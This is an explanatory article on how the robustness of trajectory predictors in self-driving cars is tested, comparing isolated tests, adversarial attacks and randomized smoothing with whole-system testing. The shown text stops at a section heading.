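# Testing trajectory prediction alone or within the whole self-driving system

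## What trajectory prediction does in a self-driving car and how its robustness is tested

Trajectory prediction is the part of self-driving software that forecasts where nearby road users, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, will be over the next few seconds. A car needs these forecasts because it cannot stop or swerve instantly, so whether it can safely enter a junction depends on where everyone else will be when it gets there. Most predictors, the models that make these forecasts, are now deep neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. Small changes to the inputs of such networks can make their outputs badly wrong, so researchers test a predictor's robustness, meaning how well its accuracy holds up under errors and deliberate attacks.

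The predictor is one part of the driving stack, the software that also handles perception, planning and control. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) dates the practice of building these parts separately to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the races for driverless vehicles that the US defence research agency began in 2004. Separate benchmarks for each part followed, and predictors improved quickly on theirs. Researchers disagree about how much a good result on such a benchmark shows about the car as a whole.

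### One left turn, from the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a self-driving car is going straight through a junction. An oncoming car has slowed down, and its driver is about to turn left across the self-driving car's path.

First, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and sometimes radar record the scene. The perception software detects the oncoming car in each frame and links the detections over time into a track. It then passes on a compact description that labels the object as a car and lists its positions over the last few seconds, often with its speed and heading. The lanes come from a stored high-definition map or from a map that the perception software draws as the self-driving car moves.

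The predictor takes the track of the oncoming car, the tracks of the other road users and the lanes, and returns several possible futures for the oncoming car, each with a probability. It might give 60% to driving straight on and 40% to turning left. (Some driving software, such as Baidu's Apollo, counts the predictor as part of perception. The hand-offs are the same.)

The planner uses these forecasts to choose the self-driving car's path and speed. If another car's forecast path crosses the self-driving car's path, the planner may plan a stop short of the crossing point to let the other car through. Control then converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. These commands can become unstable if the planned path jumps about from one moment to the next, a problem that *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*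 (2026) addresses.

The cycle then repeats in a scene that has changed, partly because of what the car just did. If the self-driving car brakes, the other driver may take the gap and turn. If it keeps its speed, she may wait. Most benchmarks leave out this influence and use forecasts that do not depend on the self-driving car's plan. Some newer predictors take a candidate plan as an extra input, so that the planner can compare how other road users would respond to each option.

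Some self-driving systems pass a grid of the road surface from part to part instead of tracks and paths. Each cell holds the probability that something will occupy it. In end-to-end models, engineers train all the parts together to turn sensor data into a path for the car, and the parts may exchange only internal numerical features.

### What goes into the predictor and what comes out

Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, write the task as a function:

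$$\hat{Y} = M_\theta(X)$$

Here $X$ holds the states (position, and possibly velocity, acceleration and heading) of all $N$ road users over the last $H$ time steps, $M_\theta$ is the predictor with learned parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{Y}$ is the forecast of their states over the next $T$ steps. Some predictors also take map data as input.

How many seconds go in and come out depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues list the settings of the main driving benchmarks:

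| Dataset | Past supplied | Length of forecast | Futures allowed per road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Dataset | 1 s | 8 s | 6 |
| Argoverse | 2 s | 3 s | 6 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 1 or 6 |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 5 or 10 |

A benchmark allows several futures because a driver's past motion often does not determine what the driver will do next. A car that slows before a junction could be about to turn, or its driver could be looking for a street sign. Most benchmarks also score each road user separately. If the predictor gives two futures for an oncoming car and two for a cyclist behind it, there are four combinations, and separate forecasts do not show the planner which are plausible. Some predictors therefore forecast all road users jointly, which takes more computation.

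### How testers score a forecast

The standard scores are displacement errors, distances in metres between the forecast and what the road user really did. Let $s_t$ be the true position at step $t$ and $\hat{s}_t$ the forecast position. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all $T$ steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T \rVert_2$$

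These formulas assume a single forecast. When the predictor returns $K$ of them, benchmarks usually score only the best one. Wang and colleagues define the best forecast, $k'$, as the one whose endpoint lies closest to the truth, and use it for both scores:

$$\text{minFDE} = \min_{k}\,\lVert \hat{s}^{k}_T - s_T \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{minADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}^{k'}_t - s_t \rVert_2$$

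Best-of-K scoring is used because a recording contains only one future, and a predictor should not be penalized for also offering a sensible alternative that did not occur.

Back at the junction, measure positions in metres from where the oncoming car is now, with the first number pointing ahead of it and the second to its left. The self-driving car's lane runs about 4 metres to its left. Say the driver does turn, and that her true positions after one, two and three seconds are (5, 1), (7, 4) and (9, 8). At the two-second mark she is in the middle of the self-driving car's lane. The predictor returned three futures:

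| Forecast | Probability | Positions at 1, 2 and 3 s | Distances from the truth | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight on | 0.6 | (5, 0), (10, 0), (15, 0) | 1, 5, 10 | 5.33 | 10 |
| B: left turn, slightly too fast | 0.3 | (5, 1), (7, 5), (9, 9) | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C: left turn, speeding up late | 0.1 | (5, 1), (7, 4), (9, 9.5) | 0, 0, 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

B has the best endpoint, so minFDE is 1 metre and minADE is 0.67 metres. C is closer on average, so a tester who defined minADE as the lowest average error, rather than the average error of the forecast with the best endpoint, would report 0.50 metres. Argoverse also counts a miss when no forecast ends within 2 metres of the truth, which did not happen here. The predictor did well by all these measures.

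But the predictor gave its highest probability to A, in which the oncoming car never leaves its lane, and the FDE of that forecast is 10 metres. Some benchmarks reduce this difference by penalising low confidence in the best forecast. The Brier-minFDE adds $(1-p)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best forecast, which here gives $1 + 0.7^2 = 1.49$. Others score only the most probable forecast. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) does this for Trajectron++, a predictor that returns several futures. Increasing the number of futures, $K$, can lower the minFDE but never raise it. Two published errors for the same predictor may therefore not be comparable, and readers need to check both $K$ and which forecast was scored.

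Displacement errors also ignore direction. A forecast 2 metres too far forward gets the same score as one 2 metres too far to the left, though the second may put a car in the wrong lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore add measures of the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. They treat 1.85 metres, half a lane's width in their datasets, as the point at which an error is likely to change what the self-driving car does.

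### Curated or perceived inputs, open or closed loop

Testers also choose where the predictor's inputs come from. Most benchmarks supply curated inputs, which are past trajectories that people or offline software have corrected. A car on the road has only the output of its own perception system. At the junction, the curated track of the oncoming car would be complete and smooth, but the perceived track might start late because a van blocked the view, jump sideways by half a metre, or break in two when the tracking software loses the car and finds it again.

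Perceived inputs also make forecasts harder to score. With curated inputs, each forecast belongs to a known road user whose true path the tester can look up, but with perceived inputs the tester must first match each detected object to a real one. Wang and colleagues found no agreed rule for this. One research group matches an object to the nearest real one if their outlines overlap by at least half, and another does so if the two are within 2 metres of each other. An object that perception missed has no forecast to score.

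Tests also differ in whether the forecast affects what the car does. In an open-loop test, the predictor runs on a recording and the tester compares its forecasts with what happened next. If it forecasts that another car will go straight at a junction and that car turns, the tester records an error of, say, 10 metres and the recording continues. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the self-driving car acts on the forecast. It may hit the turning car, or brake late and stop at an angle, and from then on it faces a scene that no recording contains. An open-loop test misses errors that compound in this way. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) aims to address this limitation with a test in which the car replans repeatedly. An open-loop test also does not penalise a predictor whose forecasts flip between "straight" and "left" every fraction of a second, as long as they are close to the truth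 on average, though such flips can cause needless braking in a moving car.

Closed-loop tests have their own scores, such as the share of the route the car completes and its collision rate. Well-known platforms include CARLA, a driving simulator, and nuPlan, a planning benchmark that uses recorded traffic. NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It scores precomputed departures from the recorded drive, and the car does not replan as it goes.

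The two kinds of score can conflict. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports an example from the driving model VaVAM in the simulator HUGSIM. The model's planned paths lay a median of 1.2 metres from the path a human driver had taken in episodes that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in episodes that it completed. These were plans for the car itself, not forecasts of other road users, so the result does not establish how far the same pattern holds for predictors.

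Testers can choose between perceived and exact inputs independently of whether the test runs in open or closed loop. They can feed perceived inputs to a predictor and still score it in open loop, and a simulator can supply exact positions while the car acts on the predictor's forecasts. In an isolated test, the tester supplies the inputs and scores the forecasts directly. In a whole-system test, the other parts of the stack are running, and the score depends on what the car does.

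### Adversarial and natural robustness

A survey by Hagenus and colleagues at TU Delft distinguishes adversarial from natural robustness. Adversarial robustness is robustness to small, worst-case input changes chosen to make the predictor fail. Defining it requires an attack model, a statement of what the attacker may change and by how much. Natural robustness is robustness to changes that are physically possible for a vehicle and look like normal driving. More broadly, the term covers stable performance under ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise, late detection or missing map data, all of which the survey includes among its methods for perturbing inputs.

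Zhang and colleagues ran an adversarial test in which an attacker drives a car near the self-driving car along an adversarial trajectory, a path that a search algorithm has altered by at most 1 metre at any point. Across three predictors and three datasets, with 100 scenes from each dataset, the attack raised the ADE by 167% and the FDE by 150% on average.

On Apolloscape, a dataset of urban traffic, Trajectron++ was more accurate on normal paths than FQA, a simpler network that takes only positions as input, but less accurate under attack. The ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 1.31 to 7.11 metres, while FQA's rose from 2.37 to 5.64. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so altering earlier ones has little effect, whereas altering any position affects the richer features that Trajectron++ uses. This interpretation rests on three models and fairly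 small samples, but the reversal itself is a good reason to measure robustness separately from accuracy.

The TU Delft survey found 17 papers that evaluate or improve the robustness of predictors, and it sorts the evaluation methods into two strategies. A tester can slice the test data, scoring the predictor only on a subset such as near-collisions, sharp turns or roads in one region. Or the tester can perturb the data by adding noise to positions or headings, deleting part of a track, removing other road users from the scene, altering the map, or running an attack. One method removes only road users who had no influence on the target's real path, so a sound forecast should barely change.

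To improve robustness, researchers can change the mix of scenes in the training data, add perturbed examples to it, change the predictor's architecture, or modify the predictor after training, for instance by deleting parameters. None of the surveyed papers had tried modifying the predictor after training. Adding perturbed examples was the common choice, but it tends to increase the error on normal paths. Zhang and colleagues found that training on randomly perturbed paths and smoothing the inputs cut the error under attack by 26% but raised the error on normal paths by 11%.

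Hagenus and colleagues criticize how the field evaluates its methods. Most of the papers they reviewed report ADE and FDE, which researchers designed for undisturbed conditions. A large ADE does not necessarily mean a collision, and FDE ignores the shape of the path before its endpoint. Few of the papers compare or combine their method with others, so it is hard to tell which methods would bring further gains when used together.

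### Where researchers disagree

Wang and colleagues see benchmarks as falling into two extremes, those that isolate the predictor completely and those that assess the driving and largely ignore the forecasts. Researchers disagree about which of these a robustness test should resemble. Some would test the predictor alone, on clean inputs that they then disturb in controlled ways, so that they can trace a failure to the predictor. Others hold that perception, prediction and planning depend on one another so closely that only a test of the whole system can show what is dangerous. A middle view is to use isolated tests to find weaknesses, then whole-system tests to see which of them change what the car does. Much of the disagreement is over the empirical question of how often a weakness found in isolation reappears when the rest of the system is running.

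## The case for testing the predictor alone

When a self-driving car brakes too late, the cause could be its cameras, tracking software, predictor, planner or some combination of them. Researchers test the predictor alone mainly to remove this ambiguity. If the tester supplies exact inputs and scores the forecasts directly, neither perception nor planning can have caused an error. Supporters of isolated tests add that testers can give every predictor the same inputs, search many thousands of cases with little computation, and prove things about one model that would be very hard to prove about a whole car.

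### Tracing an error to its source

TII EuroRacing finished second and third in the first two events of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, in which university teams race driverless cars on oval tracks. *er.autopilot 1.0* (Raji, Caporale and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's software. Its simple predictor assumes that a rival car will keep its current speed and sideways distance from the racing line. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects this assumption with each new measurement, turns the rival's recent positions into a 3-second forecast.

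To score these forecasts, Raji and colleagues needed the rival car's true positions. Their own perception software had estimated them, but any errors in those estimates would have been counted as the predictor's. The rival team, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), therefore shared its car's GPS log, which was accurate to within centimetres. Raji and colleagues fed the logged positions to the predictor and scored its forecasts against later positions in the same log.

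The median error three seconds ahead was 0.49 metres along the track and 0.45 metres across it. A quarter of the errors along the track exceeded 1.34 metres, and the largest was 34 metres. Because perception played no part, the team could look for the cause in the predictor's own equations. Most outliers occurred when the rival was accelerating, which the predictor's constant-speed assumption rules out.

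If the team had scored the forecasts against perceived positions, it would first have had to check whether the sensors had misplaced the rival. Raji and colleagues measured such errors separately in a head-to-head run against the TUM car. The median detection error along the track was 0.5 metres when the rival was 50 to 100 metres away, and 5.4 metres when it was 100 to 150 metres away. The larger error was about eleven times the median forecast error, and at that range the software also missed the rival in 35% of cases.

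The errors on the borrowed log were of the same order of magnitude as the team's estimates from its own car's logs, so they did not overturn what the team already believed. The test used exact positions, so it does not show how well the filter performs when detections are 5 metres off, as they could be for a distant rival during a race.

### Deleting road users from a clean scene

A tester can also change one part of the input and leave the rest alone. Any change in the forecast must then come from how the predictor uses that part.

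Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CausalAgents*, did this by deleting road users who should not matter. Using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, they had predictors forecast the path of the car that had recorded each scene. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who influenced that car's driver. The researchers treated a road user as causal if any of the five marked them, because wrongly deleting someone who mattered would spoil the test. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal.

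The researchers then deleted all the non-causal road users, which should leave the driver's recorded path as the right answer, and ran the predictors again. They measured the average size of the change in minADE over $n$ scenes:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\right|$$

The absolute value matters because the forecasts improved in 43% of scenes, and in a plain average the improvements would cancel out much of the damage. The results for three predictors were:

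| Predictor | minADE, original scenes (m) | minADE, non-causal users deleted (m) | Average size of change (m) | Change as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The average error rose by only 3% to 6%, but the average absolute change per scene was 26% to 38% of the average original error. A few scenes with large changes raised the second figure.

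Deleting a whole crowd also leaves an unusually empty scene, and the predictors may have been reacting to that. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones, the average change in error across all models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the causal road users instead changed the error by 0.145 metres, so the predictors responded more to the road users who mattered. The change comes from the predictor, whatever the reason for it. Whether it is a fault depends on the labels, which are human judgements. If all five labellers overlooked a cyclist who had made the driver slow down, the forecast should change when she is deleted.

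Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, avoided labels and measured the effect of each surrounding road user on the forecast. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. If $N$ is the set of surrounding road users and $v(S)$ is the predictor's error when its input contains only the group $S$, the Shapley value of road user $i$ is:

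$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

This is the average change in the error when $i$ joins the scene, over every order in which the road users could join. Suppose a predictor's error is 2.0 with nobody else in the scene, 1.2 with only a cyclist, 2.2 with only a parked van, and 1.6 with both. The cyclist changes the error by −0.8 if she joins first and by −0.6 if she joins after the van, so her value is −0.7, which means she improves the forecast on average. The van's value is the average of +0.2 and +0.4, or +0.3, so it makes the forecast worse. The two values add up to −0.4, the full difference between the empty scene and the complete one.

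Jost and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood as the error, a score that is low when the predictor gave the true path a high probability. They call road users with a negative value Super Agents and those who worsen the forecast Confounding Agents. They then compared the minADE of each predictor with all surrounding road users, with only the helpful ones, and with none:

| Predictor and dataset | All (m) | Only helpful (m) | None (m) |
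|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that the helpful and harmful influences nearly cancel out, which is a fair description of the nuScenes results but not of the Waymo results. On nuScenes, information about other road users improved QEANet's forecasts by 0.06 metres, and ignoring the harmful ones would have improved them by another 0.09. On Waymo, including other road users cut the error by 0.17 to 0.19 metres, and the harmful ones added less than a centimetre. The gains from ignoring harmful road users are also optimistic, because the researchers needed the true path to identify them.

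The researchers trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The road users that helped each copy were consistent across repeated runs, but they differed between copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random. A weakness found in one copy may therefore be missing from the next, so engineers who retrain a predictor need to test it again. These differences between copies would be hard to detect from the behaviour of a whole car.

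### How much of the error comes from perception

When the predictor's inputs are exact, errors in these tests can be traced to the predictor. Engineers also want to know how much of a car's forecast error comes from perception. They might run the predictor on true inputs and then on the tracking software's output, and attribute the difference to perception. An invented example shows where this method goes wrong.

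Suppose the engineers are choosing between predictors A and B for a car whose tracking software is already fixed. They run both on the same recorded scenes and find these average errors:

| Predictor | Error on true inputs | Error on tracked inputs | Error that perception "adds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 m | 2.4 m | 1.4 m |
| B | 1.3 m | 1.8 m | 0.5 m |

An engineer who tested only A would conclude that perception causes 58% of the forecast error (1.4 of 2.4 metres), and one who tested only B would conclude that it causes 28%, even though the tracking software makes the same mistakes in both cases. Perception's share of the error depends on the predictor that receives its output. Perhaps A judges a car's speed from its last two positions, so that a half-metre jump in the track looks like a sudden swerve, while B uses a longer stretch of the track. The ranking also reverses, since A is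 better on true inputs and B is better on tracked ones. Tests of real predictors would be needed to show how often this happens.

Several claims about causes survive:

- The errors of 1.0 and 1.3 metres owe nothing to perception. Part of each reflects the unpredictability of drivers, but both predictors faced the same drivers, so the 0.3-metre difference comes from the predictors.
- A perfect tracker would leave an error of 1.0 metre with A and 1.3 metres with B. If the engineers need less than that, they have to improve the predictor.
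- On tracked inputs, B's lead of 0.6 metres also comes from the predictors, because both received identical tracks. Engineers who kept A and replaced the tracking software could likewise credit any improvement to the new software, though they could not assume that B would improve by as much.

Testers can't divide A's 2.4 metres of error into a predictor's part and a perception part that would still hold for another pairing, because the extra error comes from the combination. In general, they can attribute a difference in error to one component when they change it and hold the others fixed.

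The deletion tests meet this condition because the testers changed the input and kept the predictor the same. Such tests don't show whether the car's perception system would ever produce the altered input. The racing team's 0.49 metres is likewise a sound measure of its predictor, but adding that figure to the team's detection errors would not have shown how far off its forecasts were during a race.

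### Comparing predictors on identical inputs

In a closed-loop test, it is hard to give two predictors the same inputs for long. Suppose two copies of a car approach the same simulated junction with different predictors. One brakes half a second earlier, the oncoming driver reacts, and from then on the two predictors face different scenes. If one car later has a near miss, its predictor may have been worse, or the car may have met a harder situation.

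Isolated tests avoid this, so testers can examine small differences. Jost and colleagues also tested adding a component that limits how much information about other road users reaches the forecast. It improved QEANet's minADE from 1.053 to 1.042 metres, but the standard deviation across training runs was 0.010 metres without the component and 0.016 with it, so the gain could be chance. The effect on LAformer was clearer. Random noise in the input changed its minADE by 1.06% without the component and by only 0.35% with it, but its error without the noise rose from 0.948 to 0.985 metres.

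Even when predictors are tested on identical inputs, which one is most robust depends on the measure. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that the most accurate predictor is not necessarily the most robust. This is true of the change in error as a share of the original error, which was slightly smaller for Wayformer than for the more accurate Scene Transformer. In metres, Scene Transformer had both the smallest original error and the smallest change. The relative measure can also make a poor predictor look robust. A version of MultiPath++ that the researchers trained to forecast every road user had the largest original error (0.900 metres) and the largest change (0.226 metres), but the smallest relative change (25.1%).

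Tests with adversarial trajectories are a partial exception. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the predictor's parameters and uses them to compute the change to the trajectory that increases its error most. Each predictor therefore receives a different input, and the tester instead holds constant the limit on the change, such as 0.25 metres.

### Searching many cases cheaply

A predictor's worst failures are rare, so testers need many cases to find them. In the *CausalAgents* tests, the error changed by 0.1 metres or less in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than 1 metre, and sometimes by as much as 8. In one scene, deleting the non-causal road users raised the minADE from 0.28 to 4.17 metres, because the predicted trajectories no longer included the right turn the driver made. A tester who could run only a few dozen drives would probably have missed this failure.

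A test of the predictor alone can cover tens of thousands of scenes. Roelofs and colleagues report that 30,000 scenes made up about 70% of their labelled data, so the total was about 43,000. Running six versions of the predictors on the original scenes and on four altered copies of each takes about 1.3 million forecasts. These forecasts don't require a car or a simulator, and a computer can make many at once because none depends on the one before it.

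A tester can also find bad cases for a neural network by following its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. A driving stack often has steps without usable gradients. The racing team's tracking software, for instance, pairs each new detection with an existing track and deletes tracks that have become too uncertain. A slight change in the input usually either leaves these yes-or-no choices as they are or flips them. A tester can still attack such a stack by trial and error, but this takes many more runs.

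Even with one model, the computation can become too large. Computing exact Shapley values for a scene with 24 surrounding road users requires running the predictor on every possible group of them, about 16.8 million runs. Jost and colleagues instead sampled some of the orders in which road users can be added, and they left out Waymo scenes with more than 24 surrounding road users.

### Smoothing a predictor with random noise

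However many cases a tester tries, the next one may still fail. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, point out that models which researchers had regarded as robust later failed against stronger attacks. They argue for guarantees that cover every change up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has tried. Researchers can derive some guarantees by analysing a network's internal calculations, but this is often slow. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times:

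1. Take a road user's past track and add random noise to every position, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ (for example 0.25 metres).
2. Run the predictor on the noisy track and keep the forecast.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh noise until there are $N$ forecasts.
4. Average the $N$ forecasts point by point, and use the average as the smoothed forecast.

If $f$ is the original predictor, $x$ the input and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise in round $i$, the smoothed predictor is:

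$$g_N(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

The method works because an adversarial trajectory depends on a precise combination of small shifts. Random noise disturbs this combination, so most of the noisy copies mislead the predictor less, and the average prediction stays closer to the truth.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tried this with 20 noisy copies per forecast. They used two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two datasets. RounD contains drone recordings of German roundabouts, and L-GAP contains left turns that people made in a driving simulator. Their white-box attack altered the target car's past acceleration and steering, which kept the altered path physically possible. They compared two kinds of noise. Position noise shifts the recorded points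 directly, while control noise disturbs the car's acceleration and steering and then recalculates its path. The table gives some of their results, all with noise equivalent to $\sigma$ = 0.25 metres:

| Predictor and dataset | Smoothing | ADE, clean inputs (m) | ADE, attack up to 0.25 m | ADE, attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| | Position noise at test time | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
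| | Control noise in training and at test time | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| | Position noise at test time | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| | Control noise at test time | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | Position noise at test time | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |

Smoothing had both its largest benefit and its largest drawback with Trajectron++ on rounD. Adding position noise at test time cut the error under the smaller attack by 72%, from 4.989 to 1.405 metres, but almost tripled the error on clean inputs, from 0.116 to 0.341 metres. This may be worthwhile, because an average error of 0.341 metres is much less than 1.85 metres, half a lane, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues took as the point where an error is likely to change what the car does. Without smoothing, the error under attack was well above that point.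 Still, a car meets ordinary traffic far more often than attackers, so whether smoothing is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen.

In the other rows, position noise made ADAPT's predictions worse on rounD in every condition, and smoothing hardly changed Trajectron++ on L-GAP. A poor choice of noise can also make an attack worse. Control noise at $\sigma$ = 1 metre, added only at test time, raised the error of Trajectron++ on rounD under the smaller attack to 10.6 metres. Schumann and colleagues state that for each predictor at least one setting reduced the error under every attack on both datasets. They found these settings by trying many, and engineers would have to do the same for a new predictor.

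Averaging also causes problems when a driver could do two very different things. In the left-turn example, forecast A put the oncoming car at (15, 0) after three seconds and forecast B put it at (9, 9). If half the noisy copies produce A and half produce B, the smoothed forecast is (12, 4.5), which is on neither path.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) proposed a remedy in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*. Their method sorts the noisy forecasts into groups, such as "turns" and "waits", discards outliers within each group, averages each group separately and gives each average a probability. They tested it on 200 inputs from L-GAP with a simple rule that the self-driving car goes if the smoothed forecast gives at least a 95% chance that the other driver will wait. They counted a decision as risky if the car went and the other driver actually went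 too. Plain averaging led to risky decisions in 7.5% of cases, averaging that discards outliers without grouping in 16.5%, and their method in 2.5%.

These are 15, 33 and 5 cases out of 200, so the estimates are rough. The measure also rewards caution, since a car that never went would get the best score, zero. Figueiredo and colleagues attribute the result to their forecasts expressing more uncertainty, which makes the car more cautious.

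### What a certified radius covers

The experiments above show how a smoothed predictor performed against particular attacks. TrajRS, the method of Zhang, Jin and colleagues, goes further and gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the past positions can overturn a "safe" verdict. The calculation runs as follows. The tester takes a recorded scene and sets a safety threshold $s$, such as 2 metres. A forecast is safe if its ADE, measured against what the person really did, is at most $s$. The tester makes 10,000 noisy copies of the past tracks, runs the predictor on each, and counts how many copies produce a safe forecast. From this count a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the true probability of a safe forecast, with 99.9% confidence. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, the certified radius is:

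$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma$ = 0.4 metres and $\underline{p}$ = 0.97, the radius is 0.4 × 1.88 = 0.75 metres. Even if all 10,000 copies are safe, $\underline{p}$ stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2$\sigma$, or 1.3 metres.

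The guarantee covers every shift of the past positions within the radius, whether an attacker or a faulty sensor caused it. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squares of all the shifts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used eight past positions per person. If a sensor shifts all eight of one pedestrian's positions by the same amount and no one else's, a radius of 0.75 metres allows a shift of only 0.27 metres for each position. An attack that moves all eight by a full metre, as the one by Zhang, Hu and colleagues may do, has a total size of 2.8 metres, which exceeds the radius.

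To cover an attack of that size, the tester would need more noise, which can make the forecasts worse. With $\sigma$ = 1 metre, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2 metres. At that noise level, smoothing raised the error of the predictor MemoNet on a pedestrian dataset from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, though it lowered the error of Trajectron++ from 0.29 to 0.26. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues attacked the unsmoothed predictors, these forecast fewer pedestrians safely than the certificates guaranteed for the smoothed versions, until the attack reached the largest certifiable radius.

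The guarantee of a "safe" forecast is weaker than it sounds. Formally, it means that at least half of the noisy copies would still produce a safe forecast if the past positions shifted. In the main experiments, a copy counted as safe if the best of its 20 forecasts was within the threshold, so the most probable forecast could still be wrong. A 2-metre threshold is also generous for a pedestrian, because that distance can separate someone waiting on the kerb from someone in front of the car.

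Zhang, Jin and colleagues also tested individual pedestrians under a stricter definition, which requires every forecast to be within the threshold. For one pedestrian, with a threshold of 2 metres, they could certify Trajectron++ and the predictor MID to a radius of 0.73 metres, but could not certify MemoNet or AgentFormer at all. AgentFormer is designed to produce varied forecasts, which helps on best-of-K benchmarks but makes it harder to keep every forecast within the threshold.

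A certificate covers only shifted positions, so it does not apply if perception misses a pedestrian, confuses two people's tracks or supplies a wrong map. The tester also needs to know what the pedestrian did next, so a moving car cannot compute a certificate for the scene ahead. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested at most 500 samples from each of two pedestrian datasets and left real self-driving cars to future work.

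A car also makes new forecasts many times a second. In an experiment with a drone controller, Figueiredo and colleagues note that their method's guarantee applies to each output separately, while the drone keeps replanning. Suppose a smoothed predictor had a 99% guarantee for each forecast and made 50 forecasts while the car crossed a junction. Without further assumptions, the guaranteed probability that all 50 are good is only 50%.

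Randomized smoothing could in principle be applied to the whole driving stack. A tester would add noise to the sensor data and define a safe result as a drive without a collision. One obstacle is computing time. Certifying one 20-second scene with 10,000 noisy copies would take about 56 hours in a simulator running at real-time speed, because each copy has to be run from the beginning. Another is the meaning of the radius. For a predictor, it is a distance in metres between a road user's past position and the car's estimate of it. For a camera image, its meaning is unclear, because a small change in the brightness of every pixel has no obvious counterpart on the road.

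## The case for testing the whole system, and the middle view

A predictor could pass every test in the previous section and still help cause a crash. Engineers who work on systems safety, the study of accidents in complex machines and the organisations that run them, hold that testing one part cannot show that a car is safe, because safety depends on how the parts interact.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

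Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out the argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), where she distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if running it does not lead to deaths or other serious losses. A system can be unsafe even if all its parts are reliable, and safe even if some are not.

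One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs probably unfolded during the descent, the jolt made their sensors send the signal that normally meant touchdown, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. The legs, the sensors and the software all worked as designed. The software would have passed a test on its own if the touchdown signal in that test arrived at touchdown.

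An error in one part can also be harmless. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a car behind the self-driving car will go straight on, but that car turns into a driveway. The predicted final position may be off by 10 metres, but the self-driving car had no reason to react to either path. Other parts of the system can also correct an error. For example, if a detector misses a car in one camera frame, the tracking software can fill the gap using earlier frames.

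A tester who scores the predictor alone can therefore pass a dangerous design or fail a harmless one. Crash records can help check how often dangerous designs pass in practice. If Leveson's argument applies to forecasting, some crashes should involve a bad forecast even though nothing had broken, and the flaw should have been hard to find by testing with clean inputs.

### Tempe, 2018

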